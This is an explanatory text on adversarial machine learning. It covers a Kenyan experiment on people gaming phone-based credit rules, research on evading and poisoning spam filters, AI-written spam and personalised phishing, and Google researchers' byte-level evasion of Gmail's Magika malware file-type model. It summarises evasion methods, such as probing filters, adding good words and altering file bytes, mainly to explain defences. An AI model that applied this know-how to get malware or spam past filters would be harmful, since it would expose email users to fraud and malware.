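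Each Wednesday the app offered participants a new "challenge", which ran until the following Tuesday. In control weeks they received a fixed sum regardless of how they used their phones, so the researchers could observe their natural behaviour.

In other weeks the app paid for a single behaviour, such as 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call. The researchers chose both the behaviour and the rate at random, and a few rates were negative, meaning the participant lost money for each call or text. Because the rates were random, differences in behaviour between people on high and low rates measured the effect of the money.

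In the last phase, from November 2019 to January 2020, the app imitated a lender. It offered participants up to 1,000 shillings if it guessed from their phone use that they were, for example, high earners or intelligent. Some participants learned only what the app was trying to guess. Others also saw the formula, with the payment for each behaviour, and could try different amounts on a calculator in the app.

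### What a text or a call costs to change

Björkegren and colleagues assume that the cost of changing a behaviour grows with the square of the change. If a change of d units costs ½cd² cents and each unit earns b cents, a person gains most by choosing d = b/c. The last column below uses the estimated c to calculate this change for a payment of one cent per unit.

| Behaviour | Estimated c | Change for one cent per unit |
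|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | 29 more |
| Texts received | 0.037 | 27 more |
| Calls made | 0.48 | 2.1 more |
| Calls received | 1.11 | 0.9 more |
| Number of people who text you | 6.04 | 0.2 more |

Texts are much cheaper to change than calls, which cost more to make. Outgoing calls are cheaper to change than incoming ones because a participant can make calls herself but has to persuade someone else to call her. Sent and received texts differ very little in the cost of changing them, perhaps because a text often brings a reply.

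Complex measures were harder to change than simple ones. The online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026) gives a cost of 0.05 for the number of texts sent on weekdays and 28 for how much that number varies from one weekday to the next. The units differ, so the ratio has no exact meaning, but variation is harder to raise because a participant would have to plan busy days and quiet days.

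The largest estimates need more caution. The figure for average call length is about 3.1 million, which would mean that paying people a cent per second lengthens their average call by less than a millionth of a second. The estimation method pushes estimates towards infinity when the data show little response, so a figure this large probably means that the researchers couldn't detect a change. It doesn't show that people are unable to make one. One respondent to a later online survey immediately saw that they could exploit payment by the second by calling a friend and leaving the line open all day.

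Even the estimates for common behaviours are rough. In a direct comparison, each extra cent paid per text was associated with about 24.5 more texts, close to the 29 in the table, but the standard error was 16. The evidence that people responded at all is much stronger, because the rewarded behaviours, taken together, clearly changed. Some payments also changed behaviours they didn't reward. Paying people for missed incoming calls increased the number of texts they sent, and Björkegren and colleagues suggest that people were texting their contacts to ask for a call.

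People differed in how easily they could change their phone behavior. Those who described their technical skills as advanced found it about 9% easier on average. Someone at the 90th percentile of ability to change found it twice as easy as someone at the 10th, mostly because of factors the researchers had not observed.

### Building the response into the rule

The rule in the experiment is linear. With one feature x, it gives a person α + βx, where α is a base amount and β is the weight on x. The person's label y is the amount the deployer would give her if it knew the truth about her.

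Ordinary least squares, the standard way to fit such a rule, chooses α and β to minimise the average of

(y − α − βx)².

It takes x from past data and assumes that x will stay the same. The robust method first predicts how x will move. A person gains β for each unit of x, so she raises it by γβ/c, where c is the typical cost for that feature and γ is her own ease of changing it. Her new value is

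x′ = x + γβ/c.

The method then puts x′ in place of x and minimises the average of

(y − α − β(x + γβ/c))².

The weight β now appears twice, because it reflects how much the deployer learns from the feature and also gives the person an incentive to change it. Changing the feature adds γβ²/c to what the person receives, so doubling the weight quadruples the distortion. With several features, the method adds up their effects and chooses all the weights together.

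The deployer doesn't know γ for a new applicant, so Björkegren and colleagues estimated how it varied among their participants and averaged the error over that distribution. They also limited each rule to at most three features using LASSO, a common method that penalises large weights and drops the least useful features. The standard rule in their comparison was also fitted with LASSO, but without accounting for manipulation.

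### A rule with two features

A small invented example shows what the method does. A lender scores applicants on texts sent and calls received. On each feature, half of them start one unit above the average and half one unit below, and all four combinations are equally common. The right loan for each person, in dollars, is

20 + 3 × texts + 2 × calls.

Texts are a better predictor than incoming calls on past data. Nobody can change the number of calls they receive, but half the applicants can change their texts by d units at a cost of d²/4 dollars. Whether an applicant can do this is unrelated to their score. For simplicity, each extra dollar of credit is worth a dollar to the applicant.

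If the lender uses the weights 3 and 2, its rule fits the past data perfectly. The applicants who can change their texts then raise them by six units, which costs them $9 in effort and adds $18 to their loans. The average loan rises by $9, so the lender lowers the base by $9 to compensate. The half of applicants who changed their texts then get $9 too much, and the other half get $9 too little.

With a weight of 1 on texts, the same people raise their texts by only two units and gain $2. The lender lowers the base by $1, and no loan is wrong by more than $3. The table gives the average squared error for several weights on texts, with the weight on calls kept at 2 and the base adjusted each time.

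| Weight on texts | Error on past data | Error after people respond |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 9 |
| 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 1 | 17 |
| 3 | 0 | 81 |

The best weight on texts after the response is 1, so the better predictor gets half the weight of the weaker one. Leaving texts out gives a larger error than including them with this small weight. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) reports a similar pattern in a simulation with two features. As manipulation became easier, the paper's method moved weight from the better predictor to the one that was harder to change. LASSO dropped the harder-to-change feature first, because it was fitted only to past data.

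The harm in the example arises because some applicants can increase their texts more easily than others. If it were equally easy for everyone, the lender could keep the original weights and subtract the same amount from every loan, much as the bank raised its threshold from 50 to 60.

Retraining doesn't solve the problem here. Once half the applicants have raised their texts by six units, texts are a much weaker sign of who deserves a large loan, and a model fitted to the new data gives them a weight of 0.3. Hardly anyone then changes their texting, so texts become informative again and the next model gives them a weight of 2.75. The weight ends up alternating between about 0.4 and 2.6. With the base adjusted each time, the error of the model with the weight of 2.6 rises from about 1 on the data it was fitted to, to about 47 once people respond. The model with the weight of 0.4 has an error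 of about 7 after people respond, which is still higher than the error of 5 with a weight of 1.

Björkegren and colleagues show the same cycle in a simulation with three features, using numbers chosen to make manipulation very damaging. The results were milder when they simulated retraining with the costs measured in Kenya. Performance came close to that of the robust rule after about four rounds, then began to decline. The decline was small for predicting income, but for predicting intelligence the retrained rule eventually did worse than the original.

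### The price of disclosing the rule

In the income challenge, the standard rule paid 0.63 cents for each call made, deducted 0.40 cents for each text sent and added 0.07 cents for each text received. The robust rule still paid 0.54 cents per call but cut the penalty for each text sent to 0.11 cents. It also replaced texts received with texts in the evening, which were slightly harder to change.

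The researchers measured error as the typical gap between what the rule paid someone and what it should have paid her given her actual characteristics. The error figures are averages over all the characteristics they tried to predict.

| Situation | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Control weeks, no reward for changing | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Reward offered, formula secret | $3.78 | $3.71 |
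| Reward offered, formula disclosed | $4.64 | $4.13 |

A lender that compared the rules on data from the control weeks would have chosen the standard one. After disclosure, the robust rule's error was 11% lower than the standard rule's, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.021). The robust rule also did better for income alone, but that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.495), since there were fewer than 100 weekly observations for each rule.

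Disclosing the standard rule increased its error by 23%. In the 2020 version of the study, error rose by about 8% when a deployer disclosed its rule and also switched to the robust method. Later versions, including *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2023), used the same experiment, but by 2025 the reported increase was 9.3%. These increases are relative to the standard rule's error when secret, $3.78. The robust rule's error was about 11% higher when disclosed than when secret.

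Secrecy worked well in the experiment because people guessed badly. When they knew only that the app was looking for high earners, they tended to make fewer calls and send more texts, the opposite of what the rule rewarded, though these changes could have been due to chance. Across all the challenges where the formula was secret, 61% of the estimated changes went in the wrong direction, whereas 75% went in the rewarded direction when the formula was disclosed.

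A lender could not count on secrecy for long. In the experiment, each challenge lasted less than a week, and the researchers made sure that nobody who had seen the formula for a characteristic later faced a secret challenge about it. Real borrowers apply repeatedly and can share what they learn. As they work out a secret rule, its error approaches that of a disclosed one, so the long-run loss from disclosure may be smaller than 23%.

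The robust method's average gain could also be smaller for characteristics picked at random than for the ones tested. Björkegren and colleagues chose which characteristics to test partly because the two methods produced clearly different rules for them. This criterion was not in their preregistered plan, and they acknowledge that it favours characteristics whose rules are more sensitive to manipulation.

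### How precise the costs have to be

The model of behaviour was better at ranking rules than at forecasting their errors. It predicted an error of $7.78 for the disclosed standard rules, but the actual error was $4.64, so people gamed them much less than expected. For the robust rules it predicted $4.02, close to the actual $4.13. Björkegren and colleagues conclude that the method works mainly by avoiding rules that are prone to manipulation, and that a deployer may not need to know the exact costs of manipulation.

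A survey of 171 people, most of them online workers in the United States, gives this some support. Respondents guessed how far Kenyans would change various behaviours for money. The costs implied by their guesses had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured costs. Respondents knew that texts were easier to change than calls, but they thought the difference was small. In the experiment, changing calls cost about 14 times as much as changing texts.

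Even so, the guesses helped with income, one of the two characteristics the researchers tried, though they made no difference for intelligence. In simulations of a disclosed income rule, the standard method had an error of $3.88, compared with $3.64 for the robust method with guessed costs and $3.59 with measured costs. These errors come from the researchers' own model of behaviour, which had been wrong about the level of gaming before, so they are weaker evidence than the field results. But they suggest that a lender without the money for a long experiment could start by asking people to guess the costs.

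### When the change itself is informative

Manipulation can also improve a prediction. Suppose reliable and unreliable borrowers send the same number of texts, so the number of texts doesn't predict reliability in past data. The right loan is $22 for a reliable borrower and $18 for an unreliable one. Only the reliable borrowers are organised enough to change how many texts they send, and a change of d units costs them d²/2 dollars.

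If the lender offers $2 of credit for each extra unit of texts, reliable borrowers send two more units and gain $4 of credit. With a base of $18, everyone gets the right loan. A held-out test on old data would have given this feature a weight of zero.

Economists call this signalling, after Michael Spence's 1973 model of the job market. It works when the people the deployer wants to find can change their behavior at a lower cost than others can. Björkegren and colleagues describe features that meet this condition as worth using even though people can manipulate them, and in their simulations the robust method gives these features more weight. They have not shown this effect in the field. Signalling also has a cost for reliable borrowers, who in the example each spend $2 of effort to prove that they are as reliable as they already were.

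The same feature would do harm if the people who changed their behavior most easily were the ones least likely to repay. A lender therefore needs to know who changes as well as how much. It can learn this only from people whose true category it knows, such as borrowers whose loans have already fallen due.

### How far the result reaches

The rules in the experiment were weak predictors even before anyone gamed them. In the control data, phone use explained less than 3% of the variation in income, so a rule based on it was only slightly better than paying everyone the same. Björkegren and colleagues attribute this to their sample, which was small, fairly uniform and observed only briefly. A lender with years of repayment records might start with a much more accurate rule, and so could lose much more accuracy to manipulation.

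The stakes were also small. Participants could earn at most about $10 a week, and few people would reorganise their lives for that. They kept the money, whereas borrowers have to repay a loan, so in that respect the reward was stronger than a lender's. But larger loans would give people a reason to make changes that did not appear in the experiment.

The final phase lasted only eight weeks, and the researchers lost one week of data to a server fault, so they learned little about what happens when people have months to practise. They also did not test complicated models, since every rule was linear and used at most three features. Such a rule fits on a phone screen, and a participant can work out what each call is worth. If a rule had hundreds of interacting features, she might not know what to do even after seeing all of it.

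The cost of manipulation can also change after a lender has measured it. If a phone company starts to sell unlimited calls, calls become almost as cheap as texts, and a rule built on the old costs gives calls too much weight. Organised fraud would have a similar effect, because the experiment enrolled individuals who used their own phones and did not know the formula beforehand. The man with 30 SIM cards had to work out the lender's rule only once and could then use it on every card, so each further loan took very little extra effort.

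## Spam filters and the first formal model of evasion

A spammer has the same advantage as the man with 30 SIM cards, but on a larger scale, because once he finds a message that passes a filter, he can send it to everyone the filter protects. Suppose he sends ten million emails, one recipient in 100,000 buys something, and each sale earns him $20. Without a filter he earns $2,000. A filter that stops 95% of the emails cuts that to $100, so he has good reason to try to get past it.

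A spammer can't change everything in his message, because it still has to sell his product. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) start from the email that makes the best sales pitch and treat every change to it as a loss. They expect that removing the product's name would hurt the spammer more than removing most other words. Adding unrelated words hurts him less because the pitch stays intact.

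For the deployer, losing a genuine email is a worse mistake than delivering spam. A recipient can delete an unwanted advertisement in a second, but may never find out that a job offer was blocked. The deployer therefore sets a high threshold for blocking and lets doubtful messages through, so a spammer only has to make his message doubtful.

### The cheapest change that passes

Dalvi and colleagues modeled this conflict as a game with payoffs for both sides. The filter's payoffs are the ones given earlier, with a penalty of at least 10 for losing a genuine email. The spammer gets 20 for each spam email that arrives and nothing for one that the filter stops. Genuine senders don't alter their emails, but the spammer can, and each change reduces his payoff.

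The filter uses naive Bayes, so an email's score is the sum of its word weights. A word's absence also counts, with a weight based on how many spam and genuine emails lack it. The email's gap is its score minus the threshold, and the filter flags every email with a positive gap. The spammer looks for the set of changes that

has the lowest total cost, provided that it lowers the score by at least the gap.

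He makes these changes if they cost less than the 20 he gains, and otherwise sends the email as it is.

Suppose a message scores 3.0 above the filter's threshold, and getting it through is worth 20 to the spammer. He knows four words that would lower the score by 1.0, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and each costs 1 to add. The first three lower it by only 2.5, so he adds all four, which lower it by 3.1. They cost 4 in total, which leaves him a net gain of 16. If each word cost 6, the four would cost 24, which is more than he would gain, so he would leave the message unchanged.

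With the threshold at 5.5 to 1, for a penalty of 10, the original message was about 110 times as likely to be spam as not. The four additions lower that ratio to about 5, so the filter delivers the message even though it still rates it as probably spam.

When every added word carries the same penalty, the spammer adds the most useful ones first. Unequal penalties make the choice much harder, because one word with a high penalty may have the same effect as several with low penalties. Dalvi and colleagues rounded the scores to whole steps, and their program then took about half a second per email in their slowest test.

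### A filter that expects the change

The filter then gets a turn. It knows how the spammer chooses his changes, so for each incoming email x′ it can ask which original messages he would have turned into x′. It replaces the ordinary probability of seeing x′ among spam with

P_A(x′ | spam) = the sum of P(x | spam) over every x that the spammer would send as x′.

Here P(x | spam) is the probability of message x among unaltered spam. The sum includes x′ itself if the spammer would have sent it unaltered.

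If each of the four words added to the message occurs in 10% of spam, then 90% of spam lacks it, so a version of the message without one of them is nine times as common among spam as the version with it. Removing any one of the four words would put the message back above the threshold, and the spammer's easiest way to get below it would be to add that word again. The filter therefore counts four possible originals, each nine times as common as the message it receives. Together with the message itself, they multiply the evidence for spam by 1 + 4 × 9 = 37. The message goes from about 5 times as likely to be spam as not to about 184 times as likely, and the filter flags it.

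Other possible originals lack two, three or all four of the words, and including them would raise the figure much more. Dalvi and colleagues found that counting only the originals with a single difference worked well in practice.

They tested both filters on Ling-Spam, the collection of 2,893 emails described earlier. In the first test, the spammer could add up to 20 words. In the second, the limit was 200 added characters instead. In the third, he could replace up to 20 words with synonyms from WordNet, a lexical database. The table shows how many of the 481 spam emails each filter missed at the lowest penalty for false positives.

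| What the spammer does | Ordinary filter | Adversary-aware filter |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94 | – |
| Adds words | 481 | 93 |
| Adds words and pays by the character | 477 | 94 |
| Replaces words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

The adversary-aware filter almost completely undid the effect of added words. Synonyms did less damage to the ordinary filter, but the aware filter undid less of that damage. The ordinary filter wrongly filtered out two genuine emails in every test, while the aware filter wrongly filtered out one in the synonym test and none in the others.

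Dalvi and colleagues explain that false positives fell because a spammer who can disguise his message will hardly ever send it undisguised, so an email that openly looks like spam is probably genuine. The same reasoning creates a serious weakness. In the worked example, the spammer would never send the original message, 3.0 above the threshold, because he can disguise it for 4. He also wouldn't change any other message into it. The formula therefore gives it zero probability among spam, and the filter delivers it.

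In the test with added words, the spammer could disguise every message that the ordinary filter had caught. The aware filter does well against the disguises it was designed for, but by this formula it would have delivered all 387 of those messages if the spammer had sent them unaltered.

### Why repeated rounds went in circles

Dalvi and colleagues also let the two sides keep responding to each other. At the start of each round, the spammer trained a naive Bayes model on the latest filter's decisions and chose the best words to add against that model. The filter then adjusted to those additions. They ran this experiment on Ling-Spam, and the spammer could only add words.

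The filter's average payoff alternated between two values without settling, much as the weight on texts did in the lender example when the lender kept retraining. Suppose "seminar" is a strong sign of genuine mail in the first round, so the spammer adds it to his messages. The word then appears in a lot of spam and no longer lowers the score, so in the next round he replaces it with "grammar". Spam no longer contains "seminar", so the word becomes a sign of genuine mail again, and in the third round he goes back to it.

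The adversary-aware filter still did better than plain naive Bayes in every round. Dalvi and colleagues proved that a stable pair of strategies exists when every possible rewrite either lowers the spammer's utility by one unit or is impossible, but they did not settle the general case. Finding such a pair requires the exact probability of every possible email, which neither side knows.

### What each side has to know

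In their game, Dalvi and colleagues assumed that the spammer knows every word's weight and that both sides know each other's costs and payoffs. They admitted that this is unlikely in practice, though they thought each side could make a rough guess. They also assumed that the spammer believes he faces an ordinary filter. This matters because a spammer who knew about the adjustment could get through by sending his original message.

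They also assumed that nobody had tampered with the training data. In 2008, Nelson and co-authors tested what happens when someone does tamper with it, using SpamBayes, a filter that learns from labelled emails. An attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could make the filter unusable. An attacker who knew enough about a particular email could make the filter remove it from the victim's inbox 90% of the time.

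In a companion paper, *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek criticised the 2004 game for assuming that the spammer knows everything about the filter but nothing about how it adjusts. In their own model, the spammer does not know the filter's weights or threshold, but he can probe the filter by opening an account behind it, sending test messages to that account and seeing which ones arrive.

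### A spammer who has to probe

In the method that Lowd and Meek analysed, the spammer starts with his ideal sales message, which the filter blocks, and any genuine email that the filter delivers. He treats the genuine email as a version of his own message with many changes. He then undoes the changes one at a time, keeping each reversal only if the message still gets through. When he can't undo any more, he tries to replace two changes with a single new one. He stops when no such replacement works.

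This never leaves him with more than twice as many changes as he needs. Suppose four added words would be enough, but he ends up with nine different ones. He can't drop any of the nine, so any eight of them fall short of the reduction he needs, G. If he splits those eight into four pairs, at least one pair lowers the score by less than G/4. Of the four words that would have been enough, the strongest lowers it by at least G/4. He could therefore have replaced the weak pair with that word, and he would have found that swap before stopping.

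The spammer can succeed without learning the whole filter because he needs only one spam message that gets past it. Learning the whole filter may be impractical. Lowd and Meek proved that when features are simply present or absent, even finding out whether a given word ever affects the result can be a problem with no known fast solution.

They tested the method on filters trained on 500,000 emails that Hotmail users had labelled. One filter used naive Bayes and the other used maximum entropy, which also adds up word weights but sets all the weights together to best separate spam from genuine mail. With a dictionary of 23,000 words, the spammer needed about 261,000 test messages to get a message past the naive Bayes filter, and typically had to change 23 words. With a list of the 1,000 most common words, he needed about 25,000 test messages but typically had to change 34 words.

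For every combination of filter and word list, at least half the successful runs came within 17% of the smallest possible number of changes, and the worst run was 50% above it. But the method failed at the first step in 16% of runs against naive Bayes and 28% against the maximum entropy filter. In those runs, swapping words between the body of the spam and the body of the genuine email never changed the filter's decision. Lowd and Meek thought a real spammer could usually avoid this by choosing another pair of emails.

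A spammer might send 261,000 test messages to find a list of words he can reuse, but not to deliver one email. In the companion paper, Lowd and Meek measured how many added words would get half of all blocked spam through. The table gives their results, with the number of test messages in brackets.

| How the spammer picks words | Naive Bayes filter | Maximum entropy filter |
|---|---|---|
| Compares public word counts with spam | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
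| Takes the first words that work | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Searches for the words that work best | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

A spammer who sent no test messages could still evade the filter fairly well by adding words that were common in news articles or online discussions but rare in published collections of spam. Adding random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, probably because so many spammers had already tried it.

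The value of probing depends on how many inboxes the filter protects. Lowd and Meek considered it reasonable to send 100,000 test messages to get ten million emails through. For a filter that protects only 1,000 accounts, even 10,000 test messages might be too many.

Choosing between the two filters by held-out accuracy would have favored the one that was easier to evade. With both set to flag 10% of genuine mail, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam on the held-out test. But a spammer who could probe the filter needed only nine words to beat it, compared with 29 for naive Bayes. The maximum entropy filter gave some words very large weights. The single most useful word supplied 63% of the score reduction that a typical blocked message needed, compared with 13% for the best word against naive Bayes. When Lowd and Meek trained the maximum entropy filter with a stronger penalty on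 large weights, the spammer needed 60% to 100% more words, but the filter was still easier to beat than naive Bayes.

They considered several defences. A filter could give random answers to some messages, but the spammer could send more test messages and average out the noise. It could look for lists of unrelated words, but the spammer could hide the words in ordinary paragraphs from the internet. They already suggested in 2005 that the spammer might use a language model to write sentences around the words.

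Frequent retraining was the only remedy they found effective. The strongest attack made the naive Bayes filter block 87% less spam and the maximum entropy filter block almost none. They then added 5,000 more emails to the training data, disguised the spam among them in the same way, and gave the added emails extra weight. After retraining, both filters blocked about as much spam as they had before the attack.

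This test favoured the filter because the spammer kept using his old list of words. In Dalvi and colleagues' repeated game, the spammer found a new list each time. Lowd and Meek wrote that they assumed, and hoped, that people running a filter could retrain it faster than spammers could find new words.

### Committing to the filter first

In the 2004 game, the filter moves last. A real provider has to install its filter first, and spammers can then study it for as long as it stays in place. *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2011) therefore uses a Stackelberg game, in which the provider moves first and chooses a filter that allows for the response of a spammer who knows exactly how it works.

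In their simplest version, a sender weighs a lower score against a penalty for changing the message. As in the Kenyan credit rule, this penalty grows with the square of the change, so doubling all the weights makes the score fall four times as far. Large weights also made Lowd and Meek's maximum entropy filter easy to beat. Training allows for the expected fall by requiring spam to score further above the threshold.

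The simplest version predicts that genuine senders will lower their scores just as much as spammers. A second version replaces the score in the sender's calculation with ln(1 + e^score), which is already close to zero for a message well below the threshold, so its sender gains little by changing it. When the penalty for changes was small, the model predicted about 32 added or deleted words per spam email and three per genuine one. When the penalty was 16 times as large, it predicted about 16 per spam email and almost none per genuine one. These numbers come from the model's calculations, but the pattern is plausible. Brückner and Scheffer remark that most genuine senders, except perhaps the senders of newsletters, don't write with filters in mind.

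They tested the filters on four collections of real email. For each, they drew the training emails from the 4,000 oldest and tested on everything that came later, which in one case covered almost three years of mail at an email provider. Logistic regression, a standard method that ignores the sender's response, did significantly worse than the second version in 57 of 80 comparisons and better in five. Most of the benefit came from the three collections that covered several years. On the fourth, which covered about three months, most methods did about equally well, probably because the mail had hardly changed.

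Real mail sent later is better evidence than a simulated spammer, but the spammers in these collections were responding to whatever filters providers used at the time. The test therefore shows that the method copes with how spam changed over several years, but not how spammers would have responded to this particular filter.

The order of moves made little measurable difference. An earlier model by Brückner and Scheffer, in which both sides choose at the same time, beat the second version in 14 comparisons and lost in 16. Assumptions about the spammer's motive mattered much more. A filter built for a spammer who wants to do as much damage as possible beat the second version in 9 comparisons and lost in 48. Such a filter guards against attacks that would gain a spammer nothing, since he wants to sell his product and doesn't care about the filter's error rate.

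Each filter in these comparisons learned from only 400 emails. When Brückner and Scheffer increased the number to 3,200, the advantage over ordinary methods shrank. A large provider has far more data, so it may have less to gain from modelling spammers and more from collecting their latest messages quickly.

### How large providers filter spam now

All of these results concern filters that judged an email mainly by its words. Large providers now combine many more kinds of evidence, and Google has published the most about doing so. Some of the old tricks are still in use. Google, as quoted by the Indian news outlet Madhyamam, says senders try to fool its text classifiers with invisible characters, look-alike letters and keyword stuffing. Keyword stuffing is close to what Lowd and Meek's spammer did with good words.

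Google responded with RETVec, which converts text into numbers for a classifier and works on all characters in every language. According to Google's developers, quoted in GlockApps' *Gmail’s Biggest Security Update*, switching to RETVec raised Gmail's spam detection rate by 38% and lowered its false positive rate by 19.4%. Changing the classifier's threshold alone could not have improved both rates. But the figures are relative to the component RETVec replaced, so we can't tell from them how much spam still gets through.

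In December 2024, Google announced that it had also trained a large language model on phishing, malware and spam. 9to5Google (2024) reported Google's claim that the model blocks 20% more spam than before and reviews 1,000 times as many user reports each day. Reviewing more reports should shorten the time between a spammer's first success and the filter's response, which Lowd and Meek considered decisive. Google had also begun to use a second model that checks hundreds of signals when Gmail flags a risky message and selects which protections to apply.

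Google's *Email scams surge over the holiday* says that Gmail users reported 35% fewer scams in the first month of that holiday season than a year earlier. Fewer scams may have arrived, but people may also have failed to recognise the more convincing ones.

Google says on its product page *Email that keeps your private information safe* that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, and nearly ten million spam emails a minute. If both figures describe the same mail, up to about 10,000 harmful emails a minute still reach people, or some 14 million a day. The 99.9% figure also leaves out false positives, so a filter that blocked all mail would score 100%.

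Google also judges senders by how people react to their mail. According to Leave Me Alone, a company that helps people clear their inboxes, Google advises bulk senders to keep the share of recipients who report their mail as spam below 0.1% and never let it reach 0.3%. Adding "seminar" to an advertisement won't reduce complaints, because people object to receiving the advertisement at all. Google can publish these limits without much risk, since the straightforward way to meet them is to send mail that people want. But complaints arrive only after the mail does, so they do little to stop a new sender's first batch.

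Honest bulk senders want to know more than this. Google reports that retailers, charities and political groups ask how its filters classify mail. Like the jazz lover, they want to correct wrong predictions, but any detailed explanation would also reach spammers.

### Spam written by machines

Language models have made it much easier to reword a message. Researchers from Columbia University and the University of Chicago worked with Barracuda, an email security company, to measure how widely spammers use them. Their study, described in Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025), covered unsolicited and malicious emails from February 2022 to April 2025. They trained detectors to recognise machine-written text and assumed that people had written everything sent before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. They could therefore count any earlier email labelled as machine-written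 as a false positive and estimate how often the detectors mislabelled human writing.

By April 2025, about half the spam in Barracuda's data was machine-written. The share was much lower for business email compromise, in which an attacker typically poses as a manager or supplier to obtain a payment. The data included only emails that Barracuda had detected, so if machine-written spam gets through more often than other spam, its share of all spam is higher than the study found.

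Wei Hao, the study's lead author, told TechRepublic (*AI Now Creates 51% of Spam*) that attackers were mainly using AI to evade filters and to remove mistakes in grammar and spelling. The researchers also found signs that attackers generate several versions of the same email. A spammer could use these versions to probe a filter, by seeing which ones get through and sending more of those. But detecting that AI wrote an email does little to help a filter identify spam, because many honest people now use the same tools.

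Personalised phishing challenges a more basic assumption of the 2004 game, that every change costs the spammer something. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (2026) tested phishing emails on 7,700 participants. A program personalised the emails at very little cost by searching the web for each person's email address and using what it found. Almost three times as many people clicked on these emails as on generic phishing emails, whether a person or a language model had written the generic ones.

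A spammer in the 2004 game stops changing his message once it gets past the filter. If rewriting makes a message more persuasive, he has reason to rewrite every copy even without a filter, and a filter would then have fewer identical messages to compare. However, the experiment measured what people clicked on, so it doesn't show how many of these emails a commercial filter would have stopped.

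## Malware detectors and what real attackers do

Malware is software designed to harm the people whose devices run it. Someone who writes malware has more freedom to change his work than a spammer, whose message must still persuade people. A malware file only has to run, so its writer can change anything that doesn't affect what the program does, and his victims will have no reason to notice.

### Changes that keep a file working

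Most files contain some data that doesn't affect what they do. Programmers leave comments in their code, documents include the name of the software that made them, and pictures can carry text descriptions. Editing this data changes the file's bytes (the numbers from 0 to 255 that make up every file) but not what the file does when opened. Malware authors can also encrypt or repackage a program, so that two copies share hardly any bytes but do the same damage.

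Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, point out that the number of changed bytes is a poor measure of an attacker's effort. A file that still does harm after 1,000 byte changes is still malware, and 100 changed bytes need not be more obvious than ten. In the best-response formula, the manipulation cost c(x, x′) of changing these bytes is close to zero. The malware author's effort goes mainly into finding out which changes help.

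Other bytes are harder to change. A PDF normally has to begin with a certain label, and many files record the size of their own parts. If an attacker changes one of these bytes carelessly, the file may no longer open, which makes it useless for an attack.

The constraints are tighter when a detector uses numbers calculated from the original object. Network intrusion detection systems, which look for attacks in the traffic on an organisation's network, often work this way. Suppose a connection has ten packets of 100 bytes each, and the features are the number of packets (10), the total size (1,000) and the average size (100). A researcher with a table of features can lower the average to 90 and leave the rest alone, but no real connection could have those numbers, because 1,000 bytes in ten packets always average 100. A real attacker has to change the traffic itself, for example by sending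 two more packets of 40 bytes. This lowers the average to 90 but also raises the total to 1,080 and the number of packets to 12, and those two changes may make the traffic look more suspicious.

elShehaby and Matrawy (2023), in *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, call a change to the numbers a feature-space attack and a change to the real file or traffic a problem-space attack. A successful feature-space attack reveals a weakness in the model, but it doesn't show that anyone can produce the file or traffic needed to exploit it.

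Payment fraudsters face similar limits. Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues (2023) note in *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* that a payment can't have a negative amount and that banks usually combine many transactions to see how a customer normally spends. A thief with a stolen card can choose the next payment but can't change the owner's earlier ones.

### The file-type model inside Gmail

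Nasr and colleagues at Google and Google DeepMind studied how Gmail checks attachments for malware. Running every detector on every attachment would be too slow and expensive, so Gmail first looks for signs of known malware, then identifies the file's type and sends it to a specialised scanner for that type. One of the tools that identify the type is Magika, a neural network that Google has also open-sourced.

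Google had good reason to adopt Magika. Google reported that it identified file types 12% better than the earlier rule-based systems and let specialised scanners check 11% more files. Magika's developers had said openly that they did not design it to withstand attacks.

The researchers found that Gmail was using the same version of Magika that Google had published, so they could test their changes on an exact copy. They first ignored whether the altered files would still work. Changing five bytes was enough to make Magika misidentify 90% of 1,130 files, ten from each of 113 types. They then required the files to keep working and tested seven common formats, including PDF, ZIP and Word documents. Changing 13 bytes fooled Magika on 90% of these files, and changing more fooled it on all of them. The difference suggests roughly how many more bytes an attacker must change to keep a file working,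 though the two tests used different mixes of files.

These figures measure how often Magika misidentified a file, which is only one step towards delivering malware. Nasr and colleagues tested the complete system in a single proof of concept, with Google's permission. They sent an altered malicious PDF through Gmail from one of their own accounts to another, and it arrived. The file also had to pass Gmail's other checks, and the way it did so could make some recipients less likely to open it. One delivery proves that the weakness was real, but doesn't show how often a criminal would have succeeded. The files in this proof of concept were the only ones in which the researchers confirmed that the malware still worked.

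Retraining Magika from a different random starting point helped defend it at first. The success rate fell to 35% for an attacker who had only the published model and changed ten bytes. But an attacker who trained several models and found changes that fooled all of them could regain most of the lost success rate.

They also tried adversarial training, which adds altered examples with their correct labels to the training data. Training against changes of ten bytes reduced Magika's accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to 97%, and training against changes of 15 bytes reduced it to below 90%. An attacker who changed more bytes than the training covered still succeeded almost every time.

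One defence scrambles a file's bytes with a secret key before they reach the model. Even an attacker who had trained 512 models of their own had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. The scrambling adds less than a microsecond per file, and Google has deployed it in Gmail.

The fall from 90% to 20% is partly because the attacker knew less. In the first test he had an exact copy of the model, and in the second he had to use copies trained with other keys to guess how the model would behave. Nasr and colleagues say an attacker could still evade the defended model by obtaining it and its key, or by testing a very large number of files against it directly.

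### How one weak component undoes the rest

An invented example shows why a fault in the file-type model matters so much. Suppose the PDF scanner catches 99% of malicious PDFs, while a scanner for some other file type catches only 10% of them. As long as the file-type model sends PDFs to the right place, Gmail catches 99%. If an attacker can get 90% of his PDFs sent to the wrong scanner, the share that Gmail catches falls to

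0.1 × 99% + 0.9 × 10% = 18.9%.

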